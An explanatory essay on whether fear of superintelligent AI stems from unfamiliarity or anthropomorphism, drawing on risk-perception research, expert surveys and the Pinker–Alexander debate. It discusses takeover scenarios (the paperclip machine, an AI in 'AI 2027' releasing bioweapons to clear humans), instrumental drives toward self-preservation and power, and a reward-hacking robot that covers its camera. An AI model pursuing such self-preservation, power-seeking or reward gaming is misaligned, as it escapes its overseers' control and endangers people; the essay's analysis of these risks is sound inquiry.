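# Is Fear of Superintelligent AI a Fear of the Unknown, and Can a Superintelligence Be Predicted?

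## The two questions and the terms needed to answer them

Fear of superintelligent AI is the worry that people will build machines far more capable than themselves, lose control of them, and die or lose their future as a result. Mathematicians voiced this fear in the 1950s, when computers could barely play checkers. By 2026, some AI developers had said publicly that they shared it. Critics say the fear comes from human psychology and has little to do with the machines. The debate involves two questions: where the fear comes from, and how much anyone can predict about a mind more capable than any human's.

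The dispute reached a mass audience in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned. His resignation posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). In *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball quotes Coxon's claim that those who build AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone before the decade ends. Ball also reports that Coxon's colleague Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science, put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within ten years above 10 per cent. Hubinger also conceded that the company has no plan yet, according to Stanciuc's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026).

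Other writers disagreed and thought the alarm revealed more about people than about machines. Live Science's *We're not about to awaken an evil digital god* compares people talking to chatbots with early humans meeting a mirror. It concludes that we project our own hopes and nightmares onto chatbots and "scare ourselves." The psychologist Steven Pinker (2026), in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, called most of the doom scenarios preposterous, and Alexander, a blogger, replied at length.

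### The terms

A superintelligence is a system that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all cognitive tasks. A pocket calculator doesn't qualify, because it far exceeds humans only at arithmetic. The journalist Jesse Singal points out in *Will AI Kill You?* that public debate has no precise definition of the term, and people tend to add to its meaning. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, a news report from November 2026, includes self-improvement in the definition. But self-improvement is a theory about how such a system might arise, and a superintelligence that engineers built by hand would be just as capable. Consciousness and malice don't belong in the definition either, because it covers what a system can do and leaves open whether the system feels or wants anything. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a lower standard, which a system meets if it at least matches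 people across the full range of cognitive tasks.

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Many people use the phrase for extinction alone, but the wider definition includes a future where people survive but can never again decide anything important for themselves. A cyberattack that shut hospitals and banks across a continent would be a catastrophe but would fall far short of an existential one. So a person can think AI is dangerous and still reject the fear discussed here. Writing in The Irish Times, Mark O'Connell worries about people using chatbots to make biological weapons, but says he still doesn't believe the extinction scenario he rejected ten years ago.

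Most of the AI systems in the news are language models. A language model is an AI system trained to continue text. Given a passage, it calculates which words are likely to come next, adds a little text, and repeats this with the longer passage. Its makers then usually train it further to answer questions and carry out tasks. ChatGPT and Claude work this way.

An agent is a system that chooses actions in order to bring about some results over others. A chess program is an agent limited to chess, since it picks moves that lead to checkmate over moves that don't. A language model that only continues text may not be an agent, but it is much more clearly one when engineers connect it to a web browser or a command line, give it a task, and let it repeatedly act and read the results. Singal writes that by autumn 2026 many programmers were supervising such agents instead of writing code, and the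 agents were creating subagents to help with the work. Most arguments about what a superintelligence would do are about agents and are difficult to apply to other kinds of system.

Alignment is the match between what an AI system pursues and what its makers or users intend. The mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, gave an example that needs no advanced technology. An owner programs a bottle factory for maximum output, and it makes so many unsaleable bottles that he goes bankrupt before he learns he should have stopped production six months earlier. He goes bankrupt because his instruction poorly expressed what he wanted, not because the factory malfunctioned or wished him ill.

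### What "projection" can mean

In this dispute, projection means basing a belief about a machine on one's own fears or motives instead of on facts about the machine. Critics make at least three versions of the accusation of projection, and each would need its own evidence.

One version is that people fear AI because it is unfamiliar, and that the fear will pass. TechCentral.ie's *Don't panic! It's always been like this!* groups AI with earlier scares such as "Frankenfoods" and "grey goo" (a 1986 scenario in which tiny self-copying machines eat the living world), and recalls 1940s newspapers that described the first electronic computers as a monster that might soon take control. The writer expects that in thirty years somebody will write a column about the Great AI Panic. He also concedes that the loudest alarms now come from the people who design the systems, which is awkward for his case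 because they are the least likely to find AI unfamiliar. In *Modern Worries*, the economist Robin Hanson gives nearly the opposite explanation. He argues that people worry more as they learn of more technologies and processes, because they can use each one to construct new frightening scenarios, and that AI is close to the peak example.

Another version explains the fear by anthropomorphism, the habit of attributing human traits or motives to something that is not human. People compete, resent and dominate, so they imagine a machine that does the same. On this account, the machine frightens people because it seems too familiar. Amanda Gefter's Quanta Magazine essay *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) makes this argument about stories in which AI develops a will to survive, grabs resources and manipulates people. The Live Science piece combines the two explanations in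 its opening sentence, attributing the fear partly to AI being new and partly to its being "disturbingly familiar". Both could be true, of different people or of the same person at different times. But a study showing that people avoid novelty would not show that they attribute human motives to software. Some of the best-known phrases in the debate could refer to either explanation. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni, quoted in The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015), could have meant by "Frankenstein complex" either dread of a new invention or belief in a vengeful one.

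The third version is displacement, in which the fear is real but its proper object is something else. O'Connell reads the AI apocalypse as a metaphor for rampant capitalism, with the corporation as the actual machine that treats human lives as raw material. Salon's *Are we in the AI end times?* (2026) describes it as the latest example of a long human habit of fantasising about extinction, and compares the talk of a race with China to the Cold War. Displacement is the hardest of the three to test, because almost any fear resembles some other fear, and a resemblance doesn't show which came first or whether either is mistaken.

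Two other charges are often made alongside these but are separate from them. Jerry Kaplan, who teaches at Stanford, said in the interview *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won’t Kill Us All* (Mounk) that extinction by AI is "a made-up risk" which exists mainly because of films and science fiction. This is a claim about where people got the idea, and it is compatible with any of the three versions. The second charge is about motive. Ball argues that the AI industry imposed the story on everyone else, and O'Connell adds that a product powerful enough to end the world looks like a good investment. This charge concerns the interests of the people telling the story and has little to do with the psychology of the people who are afraid. Coxon denied that his posts were a marketing stunt, and Ball suspects that the companies have come to sincerely believe their own myth.

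### What one might predict

The claim that nobody can predict a superintelligence sounds like a single claim. It covers at least five, because there are five different things about an AI system that a person might try to foresee:

- its single actions, such as the next chess move or the next command it types;
- its goals, meaning the results it acts to bring about;
- the results it does bring about, whether or not anyone intended them;
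- its capabilities, meaning the tasks it could complete if it tried;
- the dates at which systems with given capabilities will arrive.

A woman locked out of her flat phones a locksmith. She knows his goal because she is paying him to achieve it, and she can be nearly certain of the result, an open door. She doesn't know which tool he will use first or whether he will drill, and if she could predict his every movement, she would hardly need him. She knows only some of his capabilities: he can open the lock on a flat, but she doesn't know whether he could open a bank vault. She knows the timing only roughly, since the firm has told her "between two and six".

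It is also possible to predict the steps without predicting the outcome. Suppose the firm sends an apprentice on his first day, and he works through the manual page by page. An onlooker with a copy of the manual can name each step before the apprentice takes it and still have no idea whether the door will open. Knowing what someone can do is also of limited use without knowing what he wants. A burglar with the locksmith's skills would open the door too, perhaps with the same tools, but he would then steal from the owner.

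Sorting the autumn's claims this way shows that the two camps were often talking about different things. Coxon's sentence about the end of the decade predicts both a result and a date, and he could be right about one and wrong about the other. Salon's writer doubts that language models will ever become AGI, which is a forecast of capabilities and doesn't address what a more capable system would do if one were developed another way. O'Connell's metaphor is not a prediction of any of the five.

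### From Wiener to Bostrom

The older literature already contains most of these distinctions, though not the labels. Alan Turing warned in 1951 that a machine that can think might think more intelligently than people do, "and then where should we be?" (quoted in Wilks 2019, *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*). In his 1960 article, Wiener disputed the popular belief that nothing can come out of a machine except what somebody put in. His evidence was a checkers program that learned from its own record of games and, after 10 to 20 hours of play and training, could beat its programmer using tactics he had not foreseen. (Later writers call this situation, in which the win is easier to foresee than the moves, Vingean uncertainty.) Because people may understand what a fast machine is doing only after it has finished, Wiener concluded that its operators had better be sure beforehand that the purpose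 they put into it is the one they really desire.

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British mathematician I. J. Good extended the idea to the design of machines. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could do the same in turn. Good called the outcome an "intelligence explosion". His paper opens by stating that human survival depends on building the machine early, which makes him an odd figure to remember as a prophet of doom. He did have a reservation, which Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* quotes. He wrote that the machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep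 it under control".

In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science fiction author Vernor Vinge wrote that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly after. *What is the Singularity?*, an introduction to the essay on Ray Kurzweil's website, summarizes Vinge's view as being that no current model of reality is enough to predict what lies beyond that point. Nobody had built a superhuman intelligence by 2023, when the thirty years ended, though it is arguable whether anyone had the means to.

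The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the subject to general readers and shifted the focus of the argument to goals. His best-known example is a system that is given the task of making paper clips and converts all available matter, including people, into paper clips. He also argued for instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different final goals tend to share some intermediate ones.

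Neither Wiener's factory nor Bostrom's paper clip machine hates anybody, so the charge of anthropomorphism doesn't obviously apply to these examples. Another of Wiener's arguments is more open to it. To show that complete intelligence and complete obedience do not go together, he pointed to the clever Greek slave who came to dominate his duller Roman master. The slave had human reasons for resenting his position, and a critic may fairly ask what his case has to do with a checkers program. Wiener reasoned from both a machine's purpose and human rebellion in the same four pages in 1960, and much of what people write on the subject still combines the two.

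### How the two questions hang together

Anyone who fears a superintelligence, or is calm about one, expects something of it. If people could predict nothing about such a system, Hubinger would have no basis for his 10 per cent, and Kaplan would have none for ranking extinction by AI with the chance that aliens land tomorrow, which is also an estimate of probability, though a low one. The Live Science piece suggests that a true intelligence might notice that it depends on human power stations and technicians, and so leave people alone. Its author admits he is speculating. He reasons as Bostrom does, from what a capable system would need to what it would do, but reaches a more reassuring conclusion.

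Ignorance can be a reason for caution, but only when combined with some knowledge. A walker who can't identify a mushroom is right not to eat it because she knows that some mushrooms kill and that she loses little by skipping one. Without that knowledge, she would have no more reason to leave it than to eat it. The case for caution about AI needs a modest prediction, that disaster is likely enough to deserve attention, and some idea of what caution would sacrifice. The case against worrying needs the prediction that disaster is too unlikely to deserve attention. Both sides therefore have a stake in showing that people can foresee something about AI. If a critic argues that alarm is baseless because the future of AI is unknowable, the same argument makes his reassurance baseless too.

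## How unfamiliarity makes people afraid, and whether that explains fear of AI

The simplest psychological explanation for fear of AI is that AI is strange and people fear strange things. Psychologists have studied reactions to new technologies since the 1970s, when experts and the public disagreed about nuclear power, so there is evidence for testing this explanation. It works only if unfamiliarity makes people afraid of technologies in general and accounts for a large part of their fear of AI.

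### Dread and the unknown

The American psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues studied what people mean when they call a technology risky. In early studies described in *Rating the Risks*, they asked three groups of laypeople (members of the League of Women Voters, students, and members of a service club) and a group of risk experts to rate the risk of thirty activities and technologies. Each person gave the least risky item a 10 and scored the rest in proportion, so a score of 200 meant twenty times as risky. The League members and the students ranked nuclear power as the riskiest item. The experts thought it was much less risky, and they rated X-rays and swimming as riskier than the laypeople did.

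Slovic's team then compared these scores with the number of people each activity kills in a year, which they could estimate for 25 of the 30 items. The experts' scores followed the death counts so closely that the experts seem to have used "risk" to mean annual deaths. The laypeople's scores followed the counts only moderately. Part of the gap came from how many deaths laypeople expected in a bad year. Almost 40 per cent of respondents expected nuclear power to kill more than 10,000 people if the next year was disastrous. The Reactor Safety Study, an official assessment from the period, had estimated that the worst credible accident would cause 3,300 prompt deaths.

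The team also asked people to rate every item on nine scales, which are listed in *Why Do Countries Regulate Environmental Health Risks Differently?* The scales covered how voluntary, immediate, controllable, new, and dreaded a risk is, how well those exposed understand it, how well scientists understand it, whether it kills many people at once, and how severe its consequences are. Ratings on many of these scales were correlated. For example, people also tended to rate hazards they face voluntarily as well known and controllable.

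Factor analysis is a statistical method that replaces many overlapping scales with a few underlying factors. Two were enough here. If a hazard scores D on one factor and U on the other, its rating on any of the nine scales is roughly a × D + b × U, where a and b are fixed numbers for that scale. The calculation finds the values that best reproduce the ratings people gave. The researchers then name the factors themselves, by looking at which scales have a large a and which have a large b.

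Slovic's article *Perception of risk* (1987), in the journal Science, calls the two factors "dread" and "unknown". Hazards high on dread are uncontrollable, catastrophic, fatal and involuntary. Hazards high on the unknown factor are new, hard to observe, slow to show their effects and poorly understood by science. Dread tracked perceived risk far better than the unknown factor did. The higher a hazard scored on dread, the riskier people judged it and the more strictly they wanted the government to regulate it. Microwave ovens, which were fairly new at the time, scored high on the unknown factor but low on dread, and people did not think them especially risky. All three lay groups in the earlier study considered motorcycles and handguns highly risky, even though both were familiar.

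Unfamiliarity belongs to the weaker of the two factors, which is a problem for anyone who attributes fear of AI to it. A scenario in which people lose control of a superintelligence and die would score high on dread even if everyone had used chatbots for fifty years. People have had about eighty years to get used to nuclear weapons and still dread them. Attributing fear of AI to dread instead would not show that the fear is mistaken. People rate a hazard high on dread partly because they believe it would kill many people and that nobody could stop it, and these beliefs about outcomes may be correct.

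Studies also don't always find just Slovic's two factors. *Why Do Countries Regulate Environmental Health Risks Differently?* reports that researchers have repeatedly found a third, the number of people exposed. In *Public health crisis as a stress test*, which analyses American views of COVID-19, mpox and the vaccines for both, the nine measures did not always sort into dread and unknown. A bigger limitation here is that this kind of analysis usually starts from the average rating of each hazard, so it can explain why people fear nuclear power more than bicycles but not why Jacob Coxon fears AI and Jerry Kaplan doesn't.

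### Fear of the unknown as a trait

Clinical psychologists do study differences between individuals. Carleton (2016), in *Into the unknown*, defines an unknown as the perceived absence of information, and fear of the unknown as a person's propensity to feel fear because of that absence. This propensity varies from person to person, and fear also depends on circumstances. Someone who is afraid of dogs will react differently to a Rottweiler asleep in a cage than to one that is charging, but only if she is sure the dog is asleep and the cage is secure. Another trait, intolerance of uncertainty, is the inability to endure the fear once an unknown has triggered it. Carleton gives the example of a skydiver who knows how gravity works but not how good her parachute is. She may pack a second parachute, look up failure rates, or stay on the ground. A companion review, *Fear of the unknown* (2016),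 argues that fear of the unknown may be the fundamental fear underlying anxiety.

An older definition of this trait, in *Fearing the unknown* (Carleton, Norton and Asmundson, 2007), describes intolerance of uncertainty as a tendency to find a possible bad event unacceptable whatever its probability. One way to tell it apart from reasoned worry, then, is to ask whether a person's fear changes with the odds. A woman who refuses to accept a 1 per cent chance of human extinction isn't necessarily intolerant of uncertainty, since a 1 per cent chance of eight billion deaths is 80 million expected deaths. If a chance of one in a billion (eight expected deaths) would upset her just as much, she fits the definition.

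Carleton defines an unknown as a perceived absence of information, so learning can create fear of the unknown as well as reduce it. Someone who has never wondered how a language model works perceives no gap and has nothing to be afraid of, while a researcher who has spent years trying to explain a network's answers perceives a very large gap. Carleton also notes that unknowns don't always frighten people, who respond with curiosity when they feel sure that they can cope. More than a million people signed up for ChatGPT in its first week, and people don't usually seek out something they dread.

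### The dark room, the stranger and the descendant

Several writers have applied ideas like these to AI. In *Should we be afraid of AI?* (2016), the philosopher Luciano Floridi compares the future of AI to a dark room in an unknown building. Someone who walks in might panic about monsters, or might turn on the light to avoid bumping into the furniture. Floridi's example of what the light shows is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft withdrew after 16 hours because Twitter users had taught it to praise Hitler. He says Tay worked no better than kitchen paper, soaking up whatever people spilled on it. He thinks believers in "true AI" and those who rule it out are both mistaken, and describes them as two churches.

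The dark room in this image stands for the future, but people can inspect only the AI systems that exist now. People who inspected Tay learned what chatbots were like in 2016, but very little about the software-writing agents of 2026. Floridi's advice suits someone who fears AI only because it is unfamiliar. Someone who fears it because she has seen signs of danger has a different reason, and a useful reply to her would address those signs.

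A psychologist makes an evolutionary version of the argument in Quillette's *Irrational AI-nxiety* (2017). He or she argues that life before states and courts was violent, and that an abandoned campsite or tracks in the dirt could mean hostile outsiders were near. Natural selection would therefore have favoured people who became wary on slight evidence. Suppose, for illustration, that hiding from a noise takes an hour and that ignoring a real enemy does as much harm as losing a thousand hours. Hiding is then the better choice whenever the chance of an enemy is above one in a thousand, so a well-adapted person will have hundreds of false alarms for each real one. The psychologist concludes that the mind is "hypervigilant to unknown agents", and that AI triggers the same vigilance.

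Quillette supports this with people's fear of aliens and ghosts, which illustrates the idea but doesn't test it. People also may not react to chatbots as they would to armed strangers, given how many confide in them. The essay's most useful point is that some unknowns are scarier than others, as twenty sets of tracks are scarier than one set and a sophisticated weapon is scarier than a fishing pole. If that is right, people who learn that an AI system is more capable than they thought should become more afraid. Floridi also regards the fear as a reaction to the unknown, but he expects a good look at AI to calm people down.

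In *Most AI Fear Is Future Fear* (2023), Robin Hanson argues that most fear of AI is really fear of change and of strange descendants. Each generation's values drift from those of its ancestors, and each generation takes over power from the one before. Over enough time, this would give the world to people we would find alien, even if nobody ever built an AI. Hanson counts AIs as descendants too, because people design them and train them on human writing. He concludes that anyone horrified at being displaced by AI should also be horrified by the distant human future. He thinks people overlook the resemblance because human descendants seem to be on our side while AIs seem to be outsiders, and because AI could bring the change within a lifetime.

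The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives the fullest answer to Hanson in his essay series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI* (2024). He takes the worry about prejudice seriously, because AIs might turn out to be beings whose interests matter, and people have often treated those they regarded as "other" terribly. But he also tells the story of Timothy Treadwell, who loved grizzly bears and spent many summers living among them in Alaska, until one killed and ate him in 2003. Treadwell's lack of prejudice against bears did not make them safe. Carlsmith similarly argues that people worry about AI because it might kill them and take everything, which is very different from having grandchildren with odd opinions. They can have this worry without caring whether AI runs on silicon or has unusual tastes.

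Carlsmith also partly agrees with Hanson. According to one common argument, even a slight difference between an AI's values and ours would end in disaster once the AI became powerful enough. Carlsmith points out that people's values also differ, so the same reasoning would seem to rule out giving that much power to almost any other person. To be consistent, people who worry about AI have to explain why it is a special case, perhaps because its values are likely to be much further from ours or because it could become far more powerful than any human ever has. Hanson's criticism is fair when applied to people who never give such a reason.

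An experiment could partly settle the dispute. Researchers could describe two machines to people, one that talks and thinks like us but would kill us to achieve its goals, and another that is completely alien but harmless. If Hanson is right about the source of the fear, the second machine should frighten people a good deal, whereas if Carlsmith is right, the first should cause most of the fear.

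### Does fear fall as knowledge rises?

If people fear AI because it is unfamiliar, those who know it better should fear it less. Experts should be less afraid than the public, and regular users less afraid than people who have never tried it. This doesn't strictly follow, since learning can also reveal new unknowns, but critics who expect the fear to pass usually have this prediction in mind.

Public surveys give some support to the idea that unfamiliarity makes people afraid of AI, though mostly on questions that have little to do with extinction. Tanibe (2026), in *人工知能の開発・利用に関するリスク認知調査* (a survey of how people in Japan perceive AI risks), found that people to whom AI feels familiar are more accepting of companies using their data, and that people who think AI decides by fixed rules worry more about unexpected risks. So people's attitudes can depend on how they think AI works as well as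 on how familiar it feels.

*How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (Pew Research Center, 2025) compared 5,410 American adults with 1,013 experts, most of them found through AI conferences. It found that 51 per cent of the public were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, compared with 15 per cent of the experts. Only 17 per cent of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years, compared with 56 per cent of the experts. The unfamiliarity theory predicts this gap, but experts also earn their living from AI and get more use out of it, and the question about daily life also measures unease about jobs and misinformation.

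*Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) compares how American voters and AI experts rated 18 scenarios of large-scale harm from AI. Voters thought such harms significantly more likely than experts did. Voters who thought misuse likely also tended to expect political harm, economic harm and catastrophe, while experts judged these more independently. This looks like general alarm affecting voters' ratings of all the scenarios, but it could also reflect a reasonable belief that one kind of harm leads to another.

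*Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception and Their Differential Association* (2026) also applies Slovic's framework directly to AI. It uses data from the same wave of Pew's American panel to group adults by their pattern of answers about AI, then compares the groups' attitudes to road safety. It includes road safety because people who feel threatened by one technology tend to feel threatened by others. If the people who worry about AI also worry about traffic, some of their fear of AI reflects how readily they worry in general. That wouldn't show that unfamiliarity causes the fear, though, because cars are familiar.

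The strongest evidence against the theory among ordinary people is that they worry more about familiar harms from AI than about extinction. If strangeness were the main cause of their fear, extinction by superintelligence should worry them most, because it is the strangest scenario. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi ran three online experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, according to a summary by DIZH, a Zurich research initiative. Participants were more concerned about job loss and discrimination, which people have known for centuries, than about AI threatening humanity. Their concern about these immediate problems stayed high even after they read dramatic warnings about distant threats.

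### What the experts' answers show

Surveys of AI researchers produce very different figures depending on the question. A team at University College London asked over 4,000 researchers in more than 90 countries what worries them most about AI and let them answer in their own words. Only 3 per cent gave priority to existential risks, a result that Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* presents as a correction to the headlines. The research group AI Impacts instead asks researchers to put probabilities on bad outcomes. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, cites an AI Impacts survey of thousands of conference authors in which roughly 40 per cent gave more than a 10 per cent chance of catastrophic outcomes.

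The two results don't contradict each other, since a researcher can put the chance of extinction at 10 per cent and still worry most about misinformation because it is already here. But an open question misses worries that a person holds but doesn't mention, and a question about extinction may plant the idea. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher who took part in the AI Impacts survey and regretted doing so, told Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that the survey encouraged baseless speculation without specifying how AI would cause extinction. Katja Grace, who according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* led the survey in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, replied that at least one survey should ask whether researchers are concerned. Even her figures count against the prediction that familiarity removes the fear, because the survey's respondents publish AI research and a large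 minority of them see a real chance of catastrophe.

Field also ran a survey of his own, which is more useful here because he measured knowledge as well as opinion. He emailed 1,090 people, mainly authors of machine-learning papers, and got 111 responses. They rated how well they knew four concepts from machine learning and four from AI safety, the field that studies how to keep AI systems from causing harm. One of the four safety concepts was instrumental convergence, Bostrom's claim about shared intermediate goals, such as staying in operation. It is central to most arguments that a superintelligence would be dangerous. Only 21 per cent knew the term well or fairly well, and 63 per cent had never heard of it or had heard of it and no more. (Field's abstract says that only 21 per cent had "heard of" it, which doesn't match his own results.)

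Respondents who knew the safety concepts were more worried. The better they knew instrumental convergence, the less they agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated. Among those familiar with scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15 per cent thought people could always just turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41 per cent of the rest. But the most concerned respondents knew slightly less about machine learning. So whether fear falls as knowledge rises depends on what the knowledge is about. An engineer can know exactly how to train a language model without having read any argument about what a far more capable agent would do, while a safety researcher who knows the argument well may be hazy about the engineering.

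Field infers that much scepticism about AI risk may come from unfamiliarity with the literature. This reverses the critics' claim that ignorance causes fear, but his data are weak evidence for it. The correlation between knowing the term "instrumental convergence" and rejecting the claim that the risks are overstated is 0.23, which means that one accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in the other. Twenty-one per cent of the 111 respondents, or 23 people, knew the term, and some of them were probably among the ten or so safety researchers in the sample, who would know it from their work. Fifty-one per cent of all respondents agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AI, so many people evidently reach that conclusion without knowing the term.

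A deeper problem is that people choose their careers, and their views on AI may influence that choice. Imagine 1,000 students, half of them worried about AI and half not. Suppose 300 of the calm ones and 100 of the worried ones go into machine learning, while 20 worried students and one calm one go into AI safety. Ten years later, 25 per cent of the machine-learning engineers and 95 per cent of the safety researchers are worried, though nobody has changed their mind. A survey would find that people who know machine learning tend to be calm and people who know the risk arguments tend to be worried, but their knowledge would have caused neither. Who chooses to answer also distorts the results. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study in which 272 AI risk specialists rated 24 risks over three rounds, warns that experts who volunteer for such surveys may be more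 concerned than experts in general. Field's survey, which had a response rate of 10 per cent, has the same problem.

One way around this is to give people knowledge at random and measure how their fear changes. Field tried this on a small scale, asking respondents for their opinions before and after they read one of four randomly assigned passages. One was an explanation of the alignment problem by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, and another, included as a comparison, was a magazine article that mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk. Only 87 people completed the second set of questions, and their concern rose slightly, but too little to rule out chance. A few minutes of reading also teaches people far less than a career does. A better test would ask students how afraid they are before and after a long course in machine learning or AI safety.

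## The argument that people read human motives into machines

Many critics blame fear of AI on anthropomorphism rather than unfamiliarity. Steven Pinker has made the best-known version of this argument for more than ten years.

### Pinker's argument

*Why superintelligence is a threat that should be taken seriously* (Torres, 2017) quotes at length from Pinker's short 2015 answer to the question "What do you think about machines that think?" Pinker said that AI dystopias "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence." He defined intelligence as the ability to find new means to a goal, and argued that the goal has to come from somewhere else, because being smart is not the same as wanting something. He also found it telling that many technology prophets never consider that AI might develop "along female lines", able to solve problems but with no wish to dominate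 anyone.

Pinker's book *Enlightenment Now* (2018) adds an explanation of where the human wish comes from. Natural selection is a competition, so in our species the ability to reason comes bundled with goals such as beating rivals and amassing resources. Engineers who design a machine needn't include the rest of the bundle. Pinker suggests that their machine could just as easily think like the shmoos, comic-strip creatures that happily cook themselves for people to eat. In four steps, the argument runs:

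1. Humans want power and survival because natural selection favoured ancestors who wanted them.
2. AI systems did not arise that way, because engineers built them.
3. Only a process like natural selection would make a system seek power.
4. So there is no reason to expect AI systems to seek power, and people who do expect it are transferring a human trait to a machine.

Pinker doesn't spell out the third step in these passages, but his conclusion depends on it. A guard dog descends from wolves that fought over food and territory, and it may bite its owner over a bone. A burglar alarm has no such ancestry, and anyone who worries that it will turn on the family out of jealousy is attributing a dog's motives to it. But if the alarm also locks every door when it detects a break-in, a faulty sensor could set it off during a fire and trap the family. A machine can therefore do harm without an animal's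 desires. This malfunction isn't an example of seeking power, though, and anyone who rejects the third step still has to explain how a machine without human drives would come to seek it.

Pinker repeated the argument in a 2022 exchange with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, where he mocked the idea "that an intelligent tool will develop an alpha-male lust for domination". Readers who discussed the exchange in *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling* complained that he seemed unaware of instrumental convergence and of the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. They were right about instrumental convergence, but Pinker's remark that being smart is not the same as wanting something is very close to the orthogonality thesis. He finds this idea reassuring because a superintelligence's goals needn't include conquest,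 while Bostrom is alarmed that they needn't include anybody's welfare either.

In the open letter of September 2026, Pinker lists the paper clip machine first among the scenarios he considers preposterous. He thinks such scenarios confuse intelligence with a drive to dominate, according to IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*, a Chinese news report on the letter. He admits that he underestimated how capable language models would become and didn't expect companies to release them so recklessly. The dangers he takes seriously include bioterrorism, cyberattacks and AI agents that lack proper constraints. Someone can consistently worry about such an agent without thinking that it wants to dominate, but they have then accepted that a machine without human desires isn't necessarily safe.

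Pinker's *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026) opens by quoting the ending of *AI 2027*, a forecast that Scott Alexander co-wrote. In it, an AI called Consensus-1 covers the prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels, then releases biological weapons because it finds the remaining humans "too much of an impediment". Pinker offers this as an example of how outlandish the predictions are. But the passage is a poor example of alpha-male psychology, because the AI doesn't hate people or want them to submit. It kills them because they obstruct its building work. A critic could answer that this is still a human story, because empires have cleared people off land they wanted. That criticism would be fair if the example of empires were the forecasters' only reason to expect a machine to want the land.

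### Replies to Pinker

Michael Shermer, the founding publisher of Skeptic magazine, cited Pinker to support his view that most AI doomsday prophecies rest on a false analogy between human and computer nature. Torres replies that the AI safety literature constantly warns against attributing human mental properties to AI, and that many experts worry because an AI's mind might be so unlike ours. This is a good answer to the charge that researchers have never noticed the problem, but it doesn't prove that they always follow their own advice. Even a careful writer can easily slip, as Wiener did when he compared a machine to a resentful Greek slave.

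Torres also argues that a machine can do harm without feelings. Builders destroy ant colonies without hating ants, and a bulldozer with a shoe wedged against its throttle can wreck a city. A heat-seeking missile, an example Torres takes from Olle Häggström, hits its target without any emotion. The missile is a better example than the bulldozer because it turns when its target turns, so an observer can predict where it will end up from what it is aimed at. It is a good counterexample to the science writer Michael Chorost's claim, quoted by Shermer, that an AI without feelings will be unable to want anything. But missiles don't stockpile fuel or defend their launch sites, so the example doesn't show that a machine would seize power. Torres's side needs the further argument that power is useful for almost any goal, which doesn't depend on human motives.

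*Consciousness Still Matters*, an essay in the online magazine The Hinternet, disputes the idea that inner life is irrelevant. It mainly criticizes Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) argues that a superintelligence would kill everyone. On whether the chess program Stockfish "wants" to win, they write, "That's between you and your dictionary." The essay's writer replies that whether a machine really wants things matters for prediction, and that much of their case makes sense only if machines become conscious.

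Yudkowsky and Soares are right about chess. A player who treats Stockfish as wanting to win will expect it to take an undefended queen, and learning that it feels nothing wouldn't change that expectation. The word "wants" can mislead about behavior away from the board. A person desperate to win might bribe the referee, but Stockfish won't, because it can only choose chess moves. Engineers could give a program a much wider range of choices without making it conscious.

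Alexander answered Pinker with his own open letter, calling Pinker's public writing on AI "dishonorable". He had already complained on X that Pinker told people "we're only scared of AI because we're male", and Pinker said the accusation puzzled him. The accusation is an exaggerated but recognisable summary of the alpha-male passage.

Alexander also observes in his letter that the AI systems that are best at translation tend to be best at writing sonnets and forecasting politics, and that these systems are also better at "fuzzy" skills such as agency, executive function and working over long periods. So even if intelligence and the pursuit of goals are different things in principle, as Pinker argues, companies may keep producing both together. This doesn't show which goals a system will pursue, and a very determined system whose goal was to benefit people would be no threat.

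*Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026), a satirical scorecard in the novelist's voice, attributes to Alexander the view that a machine can have goals its builders didn't intend. This doesn't require an evolved instinct. Suppose engineers reward a cleaning robot whenever its camera sees no dirt. They want a clean floor, but the training may produce a robot that covers its camera. Pinker's contrast between evolved and designed systems suggests that engineers choose a machine's goals much as they choose its colour. But they train language models by reinforcing behaviour that scores well, and may learn only later what goals the system has acquired. Pinker could rightly reply that covering a camera is a long way from conquest, but he can't assume that a system has only the goals its designers wanted.

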